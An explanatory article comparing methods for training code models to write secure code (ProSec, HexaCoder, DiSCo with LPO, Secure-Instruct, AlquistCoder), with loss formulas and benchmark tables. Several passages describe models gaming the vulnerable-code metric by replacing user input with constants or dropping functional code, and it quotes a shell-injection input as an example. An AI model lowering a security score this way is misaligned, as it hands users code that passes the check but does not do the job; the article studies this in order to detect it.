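A user who enters `dir; rm -rf $HOME` will cause the program to run a second command, which deletes everything in the home directory. Another answer from the model might contain this instead:

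```python
example_cmd = "ls -la example/"
os.system(example_cmd)
```

The second program is safe from command injection because it ignores the user's input and always lists the same directory. It does not do what the task requires, and it doesn't show how to pass user input to a command safely. If a model were trained to prefer it to the first program, the model could learn to replace inputs with constants, which would lower its vulnerable code ratio but make its code less useful.

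A repair starts from the flawed program, so it is more likely to keep the risky operation and make it safe. The two programs then differ mostly in the security fix, which is what the model should learn.

The paper's own example of a repair shows the limits of this argument. It passes the command to `os.system` as a list, `["ls", "-la", dir]`. The idea is sound, since separate arguments prevent the shell from treating user input as a new command, but `os.system` accepts only a single string, so Python stops with an error. A working version would use a different function:

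```python
subprocess.run(["ls", "-la", directory])
```

The mistake is in an illustration, so it does not show that the training data contain many like it. But ProSec would not reliably catch such mistakes in the data, because it never runs the programs. A repair could replace the user's input with a constant, as the unflagged answer did, and the analyser would have nothing to flag.

ProSec applies some simpler filters to the security set. It discards programs that have syntax errors, and also those that are very short or contain phrases such as "remain unchanged", because models sometimes write a comment in place of the code they did not alter. Without this filter, an incomplete program could count as a successful repair, since an analyser cannot find flaws in missing code. ProSec also removes near-duplicates among the fixed programs, which it identifies by edit distance, the number of character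 changes needed to turn one text into the other.

### The utility set

Xu and colleagues found that training on the security set alone can make a model overemphasise features that are common in the preferred programs but absent from the rejected ones, and add them where they do not belong. For example, if `sanitize` appears in many preferred programs and no rejected ones, the easiest thing for the model to learn is that programs with `sanitize` are better, whatever the task.

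The original task in the Java example shows why this is harmful. It calls for a command-line program, so there is no browser to run a script and no need to sanitise the input. If a user enters `<a`, the first character that does not repeat is `<`, but a program that sanitises the input first would turn it into `&lt;a` and wrongly answer `&`.

To prevent this, ProSec builds a second set of triples, (x_n, y_n, y_f). Here x_n is the ordinary task from which ProSec made the vulnerability-inducing one, and y_n is the target model's normal answer to it. The rejected answer, y_f, is the fixed program from the security set. The same program is therefore the better answer to one task and the worse answer to another:

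| Task | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web application that displays the string (x_v) | Web application with `sanitize` (y_f) | Web application without it (y_v) |
| Command-line program (x_n) | Normal command-line program (y_n) | Web application with `sanitize` (y_f) |

A model that simply favoured `sanitize` would do well on the first row and badly on the second. To do well on both, a model has to take the task into account.

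The second row is a fairly easy test, though, because the model could reject the web application simply for not being the command-line program requested, with or without `sanitize`. A harder pair would contain two command-line programs that differ only in whether they sanitise the string. ProSec's pairs should be more informative when the ordinary task and its vulnerability-inducing version are similar, because the fixed program is then a more plausible answer to both.

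ProSec also does not test whether the normal answers are correct. If the target model's usual solution to a task contains a bug, the utility set still labels it as the preferred answer. This set is meant to preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks, including its mistakes.

### Choosing which normal answers to protect

The target model produces several normal answers for each ordinary task, and ProSec tries to include those that security training is most likely to disturb. To find them, it first trains the target model on the full security set, saving copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way. This warm-up run is used only to select data.

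At each checkpoint θ, ProSec measures how probable the model finds a given program y after task x:

r(x, y, θ) = (1/|y|) · log π_θ(y | x)

This is the average log-probability per token, where |y| is the number of tokens. Values closer to zero mean that the model is more likely to write the program. ProSec then tracks two quantities across the checkpoints:

- f = r(x_n, y_n, θ), for the normal answer to the ordinary task
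- g = −r(x_v, y_f, θ), for the fixed program, with the sign reversed

As the model learns to write the fix, r(x_v, y_f, θ) rises and g falls. If the normal answer becomes less likely at the same time, f falls too. ProSec's selection score is the Kendall rank correlation between f and g, which measures how consistently they move in the same direction. It compares every pair of checkpoints. A pair is concordant if f and g both rise or both fall between the two checkpoints, and discordant if one rises while the other falls. When there are no ties, the correlation is

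τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

With invented numbers for four checkpoints and two normal answers, A and B, the calculation looks like this:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program, r(x_v, y_f) | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| g | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| f for answer A | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| f for answer B | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.41 | −0.37 |

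Four checkpoints make six pairs, and g falls in all six. For answer A, f also falls in all six, so τ = (6 − 0)/6 = 1. For answer B, f falls only from checkpoint 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3. The other four pairs are discordant, so τ = (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33.

ProSec would select answer A because the model became steadily less likely to write it while learning the fix. This suggests that the decline is related to learning the fix and that training should preserve A. The model remained about as likely to write answer B without any such help, so including B would add little.

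Xu and colleagues chose a rank correlation because it is relatively robust. It considers only the direction of each change, so one extreme value cannot dominate the score. But a tiny decline counts as much as a large one. An answer that fell from −0.400 to −0.403 in three equal steps would also score 1, although security training had barely affected it.

The score is also weak evidence that learning a particular fix caused the decline. If the fixed program becomes more likely at every checkpoint, any normal answer that becomes less likely at every checkpoint will score 1, whatever the reason. The method then mostly identifies answers that are becoming less likely, which may be enough for its purpose, since those are the ones worth protecting.

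ProSec shuffles the selected utility pairs and the filtered security pairs together to make the final dataset, which is seven times the size of SafeCoder's. Xu and colleagues also published the vulnerability-inducing instructions. Other developers can give these to their own models, so that the flawed and fixed code in the training data comes from the model they want to improve.

### Self-written or teacher-written fixes

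The main differences between the two pipelines are these:

| | HexaCoder | ProSec |
|---|---|---|
| Source of flawed code | Three older models | The target model |
| Source of repairs | GPT-4, one attempt per program | The target model, several attempts |
| Use of the flawed program in training | Shows which tokens the repair changed | Serves as the rejected answer |
| Protection of utility | Trains only on changed tokens | Adds pairs from ordinary tasks |

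ProSec has the target model write both the flawed program and the repair, to disturb the model's existing behaviour as little as possible. If GPT-4 wrote the repair instead, the two programs might differ in their comments, variable names and error messages as well as in security. Preference optimisation would raise the probability of all the repair's features together, so part of the training would go into imitating GPT-4's style. When one model writes both programs, most of these stylistic differences disappear.

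Research on training chat models offers some support for this choice. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline preference optimisation. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers as it learns, and a separate model ranks them. In offline training, the answers come from a fixed dataset. Online training gave better results on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, even when both methods had moved the model equally far from its starting point.

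Tang and colleagues then looked for ways to improve offline training. Neither the narrower range of answers in a fixed dataset nor their lower quality convincingly explained the gap. Offline training did improve when they built the dataset from answers close to those the model would have written at the start of training. ProSec also trains offline, and its data fit this description at least roughly. The flawed programs are exactly what the target model writes for those tasks. The repairs are less typical of it, because it wrote them when given the analyser's findings.

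Later work shows that a model's own answers are not always the best training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice ...?*, trained three models either on their own answers or on answers from a fixed public dataset. The same automatic judge ranked both kinds. The scores below are win rates against a set of reference answers on a chat benchmark, adjusted for length:

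| Model | Before training | Trained on fixed dataset | Trained on own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, after one round on the fixed dataset | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from the fixed dataset. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 got worse. But after one round of training on the fixed dataset, Zephyr gained four times as much from its own answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need varied answers early in preference training and high-quality answers later, once their own output is good enough to learn from.

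*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar result. A version of Mistral with little training beyond the initial stage learned more from the answers of a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned, did better with their own answers than with another model's.

Together, these studies suggest that each pipeline suits the models its developers chose. ProSec assumes a fully trained target model, and such models tend to benefit from training on their own answers. Most of HexaCoder's models were weak coders, and the smallest, CodeGen-350M, could hardly have repaired its own code. However, the studies measured chat, where quality depends on a judge's preferences. In ProSec, the analyser rejects any repair that it flags, which should reduce the harm from a target model's poor answers, but it doesn't catch repairs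 that pass its checks and no longer work.

The type of weakness probably matters as well. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), models repaired flagged code using explanations from GPT-4o. The explanations helped most with flaws that have a local, well-known fix, such as adding a sanitisation check or switching to a safer function. If self-repair follows the same pattern, ProSec will collect plenty of examples like the Java one and fewer of flaws that require changes in several places. A stronger teacher could fill some of those gaps, but its code would look less like the target model's own.

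*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) relies more heavily on teachers than HexaCoder does. It uses leading commercial-grade models to write both the insecure and the secure program and to explain the flaw and the fix. It then restricts preference optimisation to the security-relevant tokens, which reduces the influence of the teacher's style, much as HexaCoder's mask does.

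## How ProSec trains the model and what its experiments found

ProSec's pipeline produces a shuffled list of triples, each with a task, a preferred program and a rejected one. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model ranks the two programs wrongly. By default, Xu and colleagues use the SimPO loss, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) designed for chat models and tested on them.

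### The SimPO loss

For a task x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(β · r(x, y_w) − β · r(x, y_l) − γ)

Here r is the average log-probability per token that the model π gives to an answer. ProSec also tracks this quantity to choose its utility pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β scales the gap in r between the two answers, and γ is the target margin for the preferred answer. In a security triple, y_w is the fixed program and y_l is the flawed one. In a utility triple, y_w is the normal program and y_l is the fixed program.

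This example assumes that β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, and that the model slightly favours the flawed program at first. The first two columns of numbers show one security pair over the course of training. The third shows another way training could have ended.

| | Before training | After training | Alternative ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program, r(x, y_w) | −0.60 | −0.35 | −1.05 |
| Flawed program, r(x, y_l) | −0.40 | −0.90 | −1.60 |
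| Gap | −0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 × gap − 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| σ of that number | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Loss | 1.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Before training, the model gives a typical token of the flawed program a probability of about 67% (e^−0.40) and a typical token of the fixed program about 55%. Training lowers the first to 41% and raises the second to 70%, so the model has learned to prefer the fix.

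The margin γ increases the pair's influence on the weights after the model has learned to rank the pair correctly. Without γ, the loss after training would already be down to 0.36. Meng and colleagues found that increasing the margin improves a model's answers up to a point, then makes them worse.

The alternative ending has the same loss because SimPO's loss depends only on the gap, even though the model has become less likely to write either program. The probability taken from the two programs may go to other good solutions or to broken code, and this pair provides no information about which.

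SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens because longer texts have lower total probabilities. Repairs are often longer than the code they replace because they add checks. A 120-token repair with an average log-probability of −0.35 per token has a total of −42, while a 100-token flawed program with an average of −0.40 has a total of −40. The flawed program has the higher total, even though the repair's tokens are more likely on average. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, their models produced longer and worse answers.

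The two programs in a ProSec pair often begin with the same lines. If the repair has 120 tokens and the flawed program has 100, each token of that shared opening counts for 1/120 of the repair's average and 1/100 of the flawed program's. The loss therefore falls slightly if the model becomes less likely to write the opening, a change that has nothing to do with security. The effect per token is a fifth as strong as for a token that only the repair contains, but it adds up over a long opening. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* reports that losses like SimPO are ineffective for secure code because they are not designed for such localised differences. ProSec's results are hard to reconcile with that claim, though the two projects used different data.

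### Training without a reference model

DPO, the older method, compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model:

L_DPO = −log σ(β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

This loss measures how much each answer's probability has changed since training began, but the code a model writes depends on the probabilities themselves. Suppose the pair above had moved only to −0.50 for the fixed program and −0.45 for the flawed one, and that the two programs are equally long. DPO would count the pair as correctly ranked because the fixed program had become more likely and the flawed one less likely, even though the flawed program was still the more likely of the two. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

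Dropping the reference model also saves memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, which suggests about 7 to 14 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model in ProSec's main experiments.

SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that a model trained with SimPO has more freedom to drift or collapse, especially if the training is aggressive. Meng and colleagues observed little drift in practice, which they attribute to a small learning rate, preference data that cover diverse tasks, and the general tendency of language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. Developers can control only the first two. Every task in ProSec's security set is meant to elicit vulnerable code and every preferred answer is a repair, so the diversity has to come from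 the utility set.

### The security test

Xu and colleagues measured security on 694 tasks from PurpleLlama, about a third of the full test. The tasks cover 38 pairs of a language and a CWE, with about 18 tasks per pair. The languages are C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python, the five that PurpleLlama and SafeCoder's training data have in common.

The score is the vulnerable code ratio, the share of generated code that PurpleLlama's Insecure Code Detector flags as insecure. Bhatt and colleagues built the detector to find coding practices that present a security risk, not to prove that a particular program can be attacked. It also works on code that is incomplete or doesn't compile, so a broken program passes if it contains no risky lines.

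The selected tasks seem harder than the test as a whole. Bhatt and colleagues' seven models, several of them from the Code Llama family, produced flagged code 30% of the time on the full set. Before training, both of ProSec's main target models did so more than 50% of the time on the 694 selected tasks.

### How much more secure the models became

The main experiments used two instruction-tuned models, Microsoft's Phi3-mini and Meta's CodeLlama-7B. Xu and colleagues compared ProSec's data with SafeCoder's:

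| Vulnerable code ratio | Original model | With SafeCoder's data | With ProSec's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini | 50.57% | 44.72% | 33.47% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.04% | 40.33% | 26.04% |

ProSec reduced the ratio by 17 percentage points for Phi3-mini and 26 for CodeLlama-7B, while SafeCoder's data reduced it by 6 and 12, respectively. ProSec's lead on both models is large for a test of this size.

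The abstract describes the models as "25.2% to 35.4% more secure compared to previous work". These percentages are relative reductions in flagged code compared with SafeCoder. The reduction is (44.72 − 33.47) / 44.72 = 25.2% for Phi3-mini and (40.33 − 26.04) / 40.33 = 35.4% for CodeLlama-7B.

Other ways of doing the sum give quite different figures:

| | Phi3-mini | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in flagged code, compared with SafeCoder's data | 25.2% | 35.4% |
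| Reduction in flagged code, compared with the original model | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| Increase in unflagged code, compared with SafeCoder's data | 20.4% | 23.9% |
| Programs still flagged after ProSec | 33.5% | 26.0% |

The lay summary that Xu and colleagues wrote for the conference describes the models as "25–35% more secure" without saying that the comparison is with SafeCoder. Readers will probably take the figure as the improvement over an untrained model, which is larger. The detector still flags between a quarter and a third of what the trained models write for these tasks, although the summary might lead readers to think that most of the problem is gone.

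The comparison also puts SafeCoder's full method at a disadvantage. Phi3-mini and CodeLlama-7B were already instruction-tuned, and He and colleagues say that SafeCoder does not address such models. The comparison is relevant to developers who start from an instruction-tuned model, but it does not show which method would work better for those who have yet to do the instruction tuning.

### Two sizes for SafeCoder's dataset

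Xu and colleagues say in one place that SafeCoder's dataset has 465 entries and in another that it has about 1,500. Both figures can be right, because 465 counts only the fixes that He and colleagues newly collected from GitHub. He and colleagues then added the 803 pairs from SVEN, for a total of 1,268, and set aside a tenth for validation.

The rest of the difference probably comes from duplicated examples. Some combinations of language and weakness had only one or two examples, so He and colleagues copied examples at random until each combination had at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models. With a minimum of 20, their published counts imply roughly 400 copies, which brings the total to between 1,500 and 1,700, depending on whether the validation examples count.

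The statement that ProSec's dataset is seven times larger implies about 10,000 triples if the base is 1,500, but only about 3,300 if it is 465. The 1,500 figure is the more sensible base because it is closer to what SafeCoder trains on, though a good part of it is repetition.

### Better data or more data

To check whether ProSec's advantage came entirely from having more examples, Xu and colleagues compared equal amounts of ProSec and SafeCoder data. The vulnerable code ratio was 28.9% with ProSec's data and 33.1% with SafeCoder's.

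ProSec's examples are therefore somewhat better individually, but the lead is much smaller than in the main results, with a relative reduction of about 13% compared with 25% and 35%. The 33.1% matches neither of SafeCoder's figures in the main experiments, so the set-ups evidently differ and the comparison is rough. If it holds even approximately, half or more of ProSec's advantage in the main results comes from having more examples, which are easier to add when the data is synthetic.

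Xu and colleagues also trained with preference losses other than SimPO. The same dataset works with these losses unchanged, so a developer worried about drift could use DPO, which keeps a reference model.

ProSec also reduced the vulnerable code ratio of three more models by 7.3 to 12.5 points, which shows that the method works beyond the two models in the main experiments. These reductions are well below the 17 and 26 points in those experiments, so the halving of CodeLlama-7B's ratio is better read as the top of the range than as a typical result. Hugging Face hosts trained versions of CodeLlama-7B, Phi4-mini and Llama-3.2-1B under *Released ProSec Checkpoints & ProSec paper*.

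### Utility, and a model that scored 6%

Xu and colleagues report that ProSec did not degrade the models' utility. They measured utility on general coding problems, including HumanEval's, which would not show a drop in utility on the 694 security tasks. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) scored security and functionality together. CodeLlama-7B got 11.6 with ProSec and 20.0 without it.

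One of the utility scores also looks like a measurement error. Xu and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scores 10.61% on HumanEval. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), the base version, before instruction tuning, solves 52.4% of the problems in Python and averages 48.0% over eight languages, with a low of 24.7% in Bash. Instruction tuning is very unlikely to have destroyed most of that ability. More likely, the test harness failed to extract the code from the model's answers or had a similar fault. If the test missed most of the model's ability, it cannot show whether security training reduced that ability.

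One experiment in the paper varies the amount of utility data in the training mix. With only a little, the vulnerable code ratio fell to about 6%, compared with 26% and 33% in the main results, but utility dropped sharply to about 15%.

Choosing a model by its security score alone would mean choosing this one, which produces flagged code about a fifth as often as the finished Phi3-mini but is close to useless for programming. If its 15% utility score carried over to the security tasks, at most 15 in 100 of its programs could both work and pass the detector.

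The collapse fits what Xu and colleagues expected from training on security pairs alone. It also fits Meng and colleagues' explanation that SimPO models usually keep their earlier skills because they train on diverse tasks, since removing the utility data removes those tasks.

Tang and colleagues observed the same general pattern in chat models. As preference training moved a model further from its starting point, the quality of its answers first rose and then fell, in both online and offline training. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The detector's ratio is such a measure. Up to a point, a model lowers the ratio by writing safer code, but after that it can lower the ratio further by leaving out functional code.

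Before ProSec, Bhatt and colleagues warned in 2023 that models that produce unusable code may do well on insecurity metrics. They therefore added a rough quality score to PurpleLlama that measures how closely an answer's text resembles the original code behind the task. This score should expose a model that writes gibberish, but a program can closely resemble the original and still fail. The problem also occurs without deliberately unbalanced training. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), between 37% and 60% of the outputs from SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec counted as secure but did not work.

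The finished models kept their scores on general coding problems, unlike the 6% model, so ProSec's main results don't necessarily come from broken code. But the fall from 52% to 26% is not enough evidence on its own, because ProSec does not report how often the models' code for the security tasks was both secure and functional, before and after training.

### The limits that Xu and colleagues name

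Xu and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. The first is that ProSec trains offline, on a fixed dataset. As the model improves, it stops making some of the mistakes in the data and may start making others that the dataset has no pairs for. A developer could run the whole pipeline again on the trained model, but this would require generating, analysing and repairing a new set of programs.

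Tang and colleagues also found that models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling good answers from bad ones, but wrote worse answers. Across their experiments, the two abilities were largely unrelated.

SimPO's loss shows how this can happen. In the worked example, the loss fell because the model learned to rank a repaired program above a flawed one. When the model later faces a similar task, it writes a new program token by token rather than choosing between those two, and the new program may contain the same flaw in a form unlike either program in the pair.

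The second limitation is that the model does not learn to reason about security before it writes code. During data generation, it explained and planned its repairs, which is similar, but the training triples keep only the finished program.

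## Other recipes for synthetic secure code

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, by Mohammad Saqib of Stony Brook University and three colleagues, introduces a dataset called DiSCo and a loss called Localized Preference Optimization (LPO). DiSCo contains 9,987 pairs of Python programs and includes the security reasoning that ProSec's training triples leave out.

The teacher model is GPT-4o, and the pipeline works as follows:

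1. Saqib's team collected 534 security issues from MITRE's catalogue and the documentation of two analysers, CodeQL and Bandit. They also listed 75 Python libraries that are prone to security problems.
2. Each prompt combines an issue with a library. Simpler prompts mostly produced easy examples of common weaknesses.
3. GPT-4o writes a coding task, an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation of each.
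4. CodeQL and Bandit check the secure program, and GPT-4o revises it once using their findings.

The revision was necessary because the analysers found problems in 37.4% of the programs that GPT-4o had written as secure. One revision reduced this to 12.7%. Unlike HexaCoder and ProSec, DiSCo keeps the programs that still fail the check. Saqib's team tested this choice by training StarCoder2-7B on four versions of the data:

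| Version of the data | "Secure" programs with a flaw | Trained model's programs flagged | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One revision (used in DiSCo) | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One revision, flawed examples removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three revisions | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

The first revision made a large difference, but removing the examples that were still flawed had almost no effect. Further revisions led GPT-4o to write overcomplicated code. A pipeline may therefore not need to discard every repair that an analyser flags, although this result comes from one model.

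### A loss on the tokens that differ

Ordinary fine-tuning first teaches the model to write an explanation of the security risk followed by the secure program. LPO then trains it to prefer the secure program to the insecure one.

SimPO, the loss that ProSec uses, averages over every token in each program. Saqib's team argue that this dilutes the few tokens that matter for security. LPO keeps SimPO's form but adds a mask m, which is 1 for tokens that differ between the two programs and 0 for the rest. As in HexaCoder's masked loss, Python's `difflib` finds the differences. For a secure program y_w and an insecure program y_l,

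Δ = (β/|y_w|) · Σ m_t · log π(y_w,t) − (β/|y_l|) · Σ m_t · log π(y_l,t)

L = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α · Σ (1 − m_t) · log π(y_w,t)

Here π(y_w,t) is the probability of token t given everything before it. The second term of L is ordinary fine-tuning on the tokens outside the mask, including the explanation, and is meant to protect utility.

As an example, take two 100-token programs that read a settings file. The insecure one calls `yaml.unsafe_load`, which can run commands hidden in the file, and the secure one calls `yaml.safe_load`. Assume that they differ in a single token and that the model gives them these total log-probabilities:

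| Part of the program | Secure | Insecure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, 60 tokens | −18.0 | −18.0 | 0 |
| The token that differs | −2.3 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Ending, 39 tokens | −13.0 | −11.6 | −1.4 |
| Whole program | −33.3 | −30.3 | −3.0 |

The opening cancels out because the programs have the same length. The ending is the same text in both, but its probability differs because it follows a different call in each. Nearly half of the gap that SimPO measures comes from this ending, whereas LPO counts only the −1.6. SimPO could narrow the gap by making the ending less likely after `unsafe_load`, without making the model less likely to write `unsafe_load`.

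The mask also makes the margin γ much harder to reach. Saqib's team set β to 10 and γ to 5.4. Since LPO still divides by the length of the whole program, the difference on that one token would have to reach 54 for the pair to meet its margin. Even if training made `safe` almost certain and `unsafe` a one-in-a-million choice, the difference would be only about 14 and the loss would still push at 98% of full strength, so in effect LPO never treats such a pair as learned. This probably helps explain why the second term is needed. Without that term, StarCoder2's flagged share fell further, from 11.4% to 8.0%, but its pass@1 on HumanEval dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%.

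### What the localised loss adds

Saqib's team trained four models and compared LPO with SafeCoder and with other ways of training on DiSCo. The table gives the share of valid programs in which CodeQL or Bandit found any flaw on SecurityEval, a set of Python prompts that tend to elicit insecure code:

| Model | Original | SafeCoder | DiSCo, fine-tuning only | DiSCo, SimPO | DiSCo, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
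| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.0% | 50.9% | 29.3% | 28.8% | 20.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 51.7% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 50.3% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 14.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 49.8% | 31.6% | 32.0% | 11.4% |

Fine-tuning on the secure programs and their explanations roughly halved the share of code that was flagged. Adding SimPO reduced that share almost no further, and DPO did no better, but LPO cut it by another 8 to 20 percentage points. Across four security tests, LPO gave the best result in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

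These results also clarify the team's claim that SimPO is ineffective for secure code. The team applied SimPO to models already fine-tuned on the same secure programs. ProSec applied it to models that had not been trained on the repairs, so those models had more left to learn.

Fine-tuning on DiSCo raised all four models' scores on HumanEval and on MBXP, another set of short programming problems. LPO then lowered all four MBXP scores, and Mistral's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 37.1% to 28.7%. All four models still scored higher than the originals on both benchmarks. The errors the team inspected included needless error handling and wrappers around simple library calls.

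The explanations mattered more for utility than for security. Without them, the share of StarCoder2's code that was flagged rose only from 11.4% to 12.2%, but its pass@1 on HumanEval halved to 18.8%. The team suggest that reasoning keeps the model from focusing on security alone.

DiSCo covers 431 CWEs, while HexaCoder covers eleven. To test whether this breadth helps with unfamiliar weaknesses, the team removed from the training data every CWE that appears in SecurityEval or a second test. After training on the remaining data, StarCoder2 produced flagged code 16.6% of the time on SecurityEval, compared with 11.4% after training on the full data and 56.3% before either. This is much better transfer than SafeCoder achieved. However, MITRE's catalogue often gives one mistake several numbers, so the remaining data may have contained the same mistakes under other numbers.

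### Secure-Instruct and the value of flawed code

HexaCoder, ProSec and DiSCo all put effort into producing flawed programs. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that effort is worthwhile. The researchers gave MITRE's descriptions and code examples for 44 CWEs to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used the models to generate data in two ways.

In the first scheme, the teachers wrote 1,560 programs that were meant to be vulnerable. Li and colleagues kept only the 475 in which CodeQL and SonarQube, another static analyser, both found the same flaw. The teachers then wrote five repairs for each, and the analysers checked the repairs. Removing overlap with the tests left 856 pairs covering 25 CWEs. Li and colleagues trained on these with SafeCoder's loss and mixed in ordinary coding examples.

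In the second scheme, the teachers wrote secure programs directly. Li and colleagues kept 15,600 that passed both analysers, covering all 44 CWEs. As in the first scheme, a language model then wrote a task description for each program. The team used the set for ordinary instruction tuning. The whole set cost about 224 US dollars to generate.

Li and colleagues measured security with CWEBench, their own set of 93 scenarios, using CodeQL as the oracle:

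| Share of programs judged secure | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGen2-7B | Mistral-7B | StarCoder-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 48.8% | 51.5% | 55.4% |
| SafeCoder | 60.6% | – | 60.4% | – |
| 856 pairs | 64.4% | 49.0% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| 865 secure programs | 61.9% | 49.1% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| 15,600 secure programs | 69.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 28.5% is relative. In absolute terms, the full secure set raised the share of secure programs by an average of 14 percentage points.

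When the datasets were nearly equal in size, training on secure programs alone worked as well as training on pairs of flawed and secure programs. This weakens Hajipour and colleagues' case against training on secure code alone, at least for models that are good enough to write it on request. However, the smaller secure set covered all 78 combinations of language and CWE, while the pairs covered only 39, and this broader coverage may have made up for the missing flawed programs.

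How much flawed programs help also seems to depend on the loss. They brought no measurable gain with SafeCoder's loss here, or with DPO or SimPO after fine-tuning on DiSCo, but they brought a large one with LPO. Li and colleagues did not try a preference loss on their pairs.

On CWEval, which tests whether code is both functional and secure, the gains varied by model. With the full secure set, CodeLlama's func-sec@1 rose from 8.9% to 22.9% and Mistral's from 12.5% to 18.3%. CodeGen2 stayed at about 7.5%, and StarCoder-1B went from 6.1% to 7.4%. SafeCoder's versions of CodeLlama and Mistral did slightly worse than the originals.

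The pairs were also riskier for utility. They raised pass@1 on HumanEval for CodeLlama and Mistral but cut it from 15.3% to 8.1% for CodeGen2 and from 11.7% to 6.7% for StarCoder-1B. Li and colleagues suggest that StarCoder-1B's score fell because the model is small, but size cannot explain the drop for CodeGen2, which is as large as the two models that improved.

### Writing safe code and refusing harmful requests

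The methods so far aim only to give honest users code without flaws. A developer may also want a model to refuse requests for malware. Such a model should still write a secure login page for an honest user who asks for one, but it should give no code to someone who asks for ransomware.

In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest between university teams, some teams tried to make code models produce vulnerable or malicious code, and others defended the models. The defenders all started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the rules barred them from using static analysers in the finished system.

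*AlquistCoder* (Kobza, Černý and colleagues) describes an entry from the Czech Technical University in Prague. The team generated about 500,000 synthetic examples for fine-tuning and added about 200,000 public ones. The synthetic data come from "constitutions", the team's term for lists of features that examples should cover, such as weakness types and programming topics. Prompts combine items from these lists, language models write the tasks and answers, and other models filter or correct the results.

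For the secure-coding data, Mistral Large 2 writes a flawed program for a given CWE and topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a plausible user request about the program and a repaired version of it. The repaired version has to pass Amazon's analyser, CodeGuru. The refusal data pair malicious requests with polite explanations of why the model will not help.

After fine-tuning, Kobza and colleagues applied DPO. In the most valuable secure coding pairs, the rejected program is the target model's own flawed answer, as in ProSec, and the preferred program comes from Claude. In the refusal pairs, the preferred answer is Claude's refusal, and the rejected answer is an attempt to help written by Mistral Large 2, which has weaker safeguards.

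They chose DPO because they wanted a loss that compares whole answers, since a vulnerability can depend on code in several places. This is nearly the opposite of the argument for LPO. Each choice suits its data. GPT-4o wrote both programs in a DiSCo pair, so they are nearly identical and a mask can isolate the fix. Two programs by different models may differ in almost every line, so a mask could cover most of the code.

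The contest system's score on the team's own secure coding test rose from 42.8% for the starting model to 73.6% after fine-tuning and 91.2% after DPO. The last two scores were measured with separate classifiers screening requests and answers. The team also tested the model without the classifiers on the Python part of CyberSecEval 2. The classifiers made little difference to security there, raising the share of answers to instructions that passed from 92.6% to 94.0%. But they also raised the share of legitimate security questions that the system refused from 3.9% to 12.0%.

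In a later article, also called *AlquistCoder*, Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The public data, in CIIRC-NLP's *AlquistCoder-1* collection, comprise 140,000 fine-tuning examples and 6,690 preference pairs. CIIRC's *Model Card for AlquistCoder (DPO)* (2025) gives these results:

| | Phi-4-mini | AlquistCoder |
|---|---|---|
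| Vulnerable code ratio, VulnBench (the team's own test) | 49.7% | 15.1% |
| Vulnerable code ratio, CyberSecEval code completion | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 74.4% | 77.4% |

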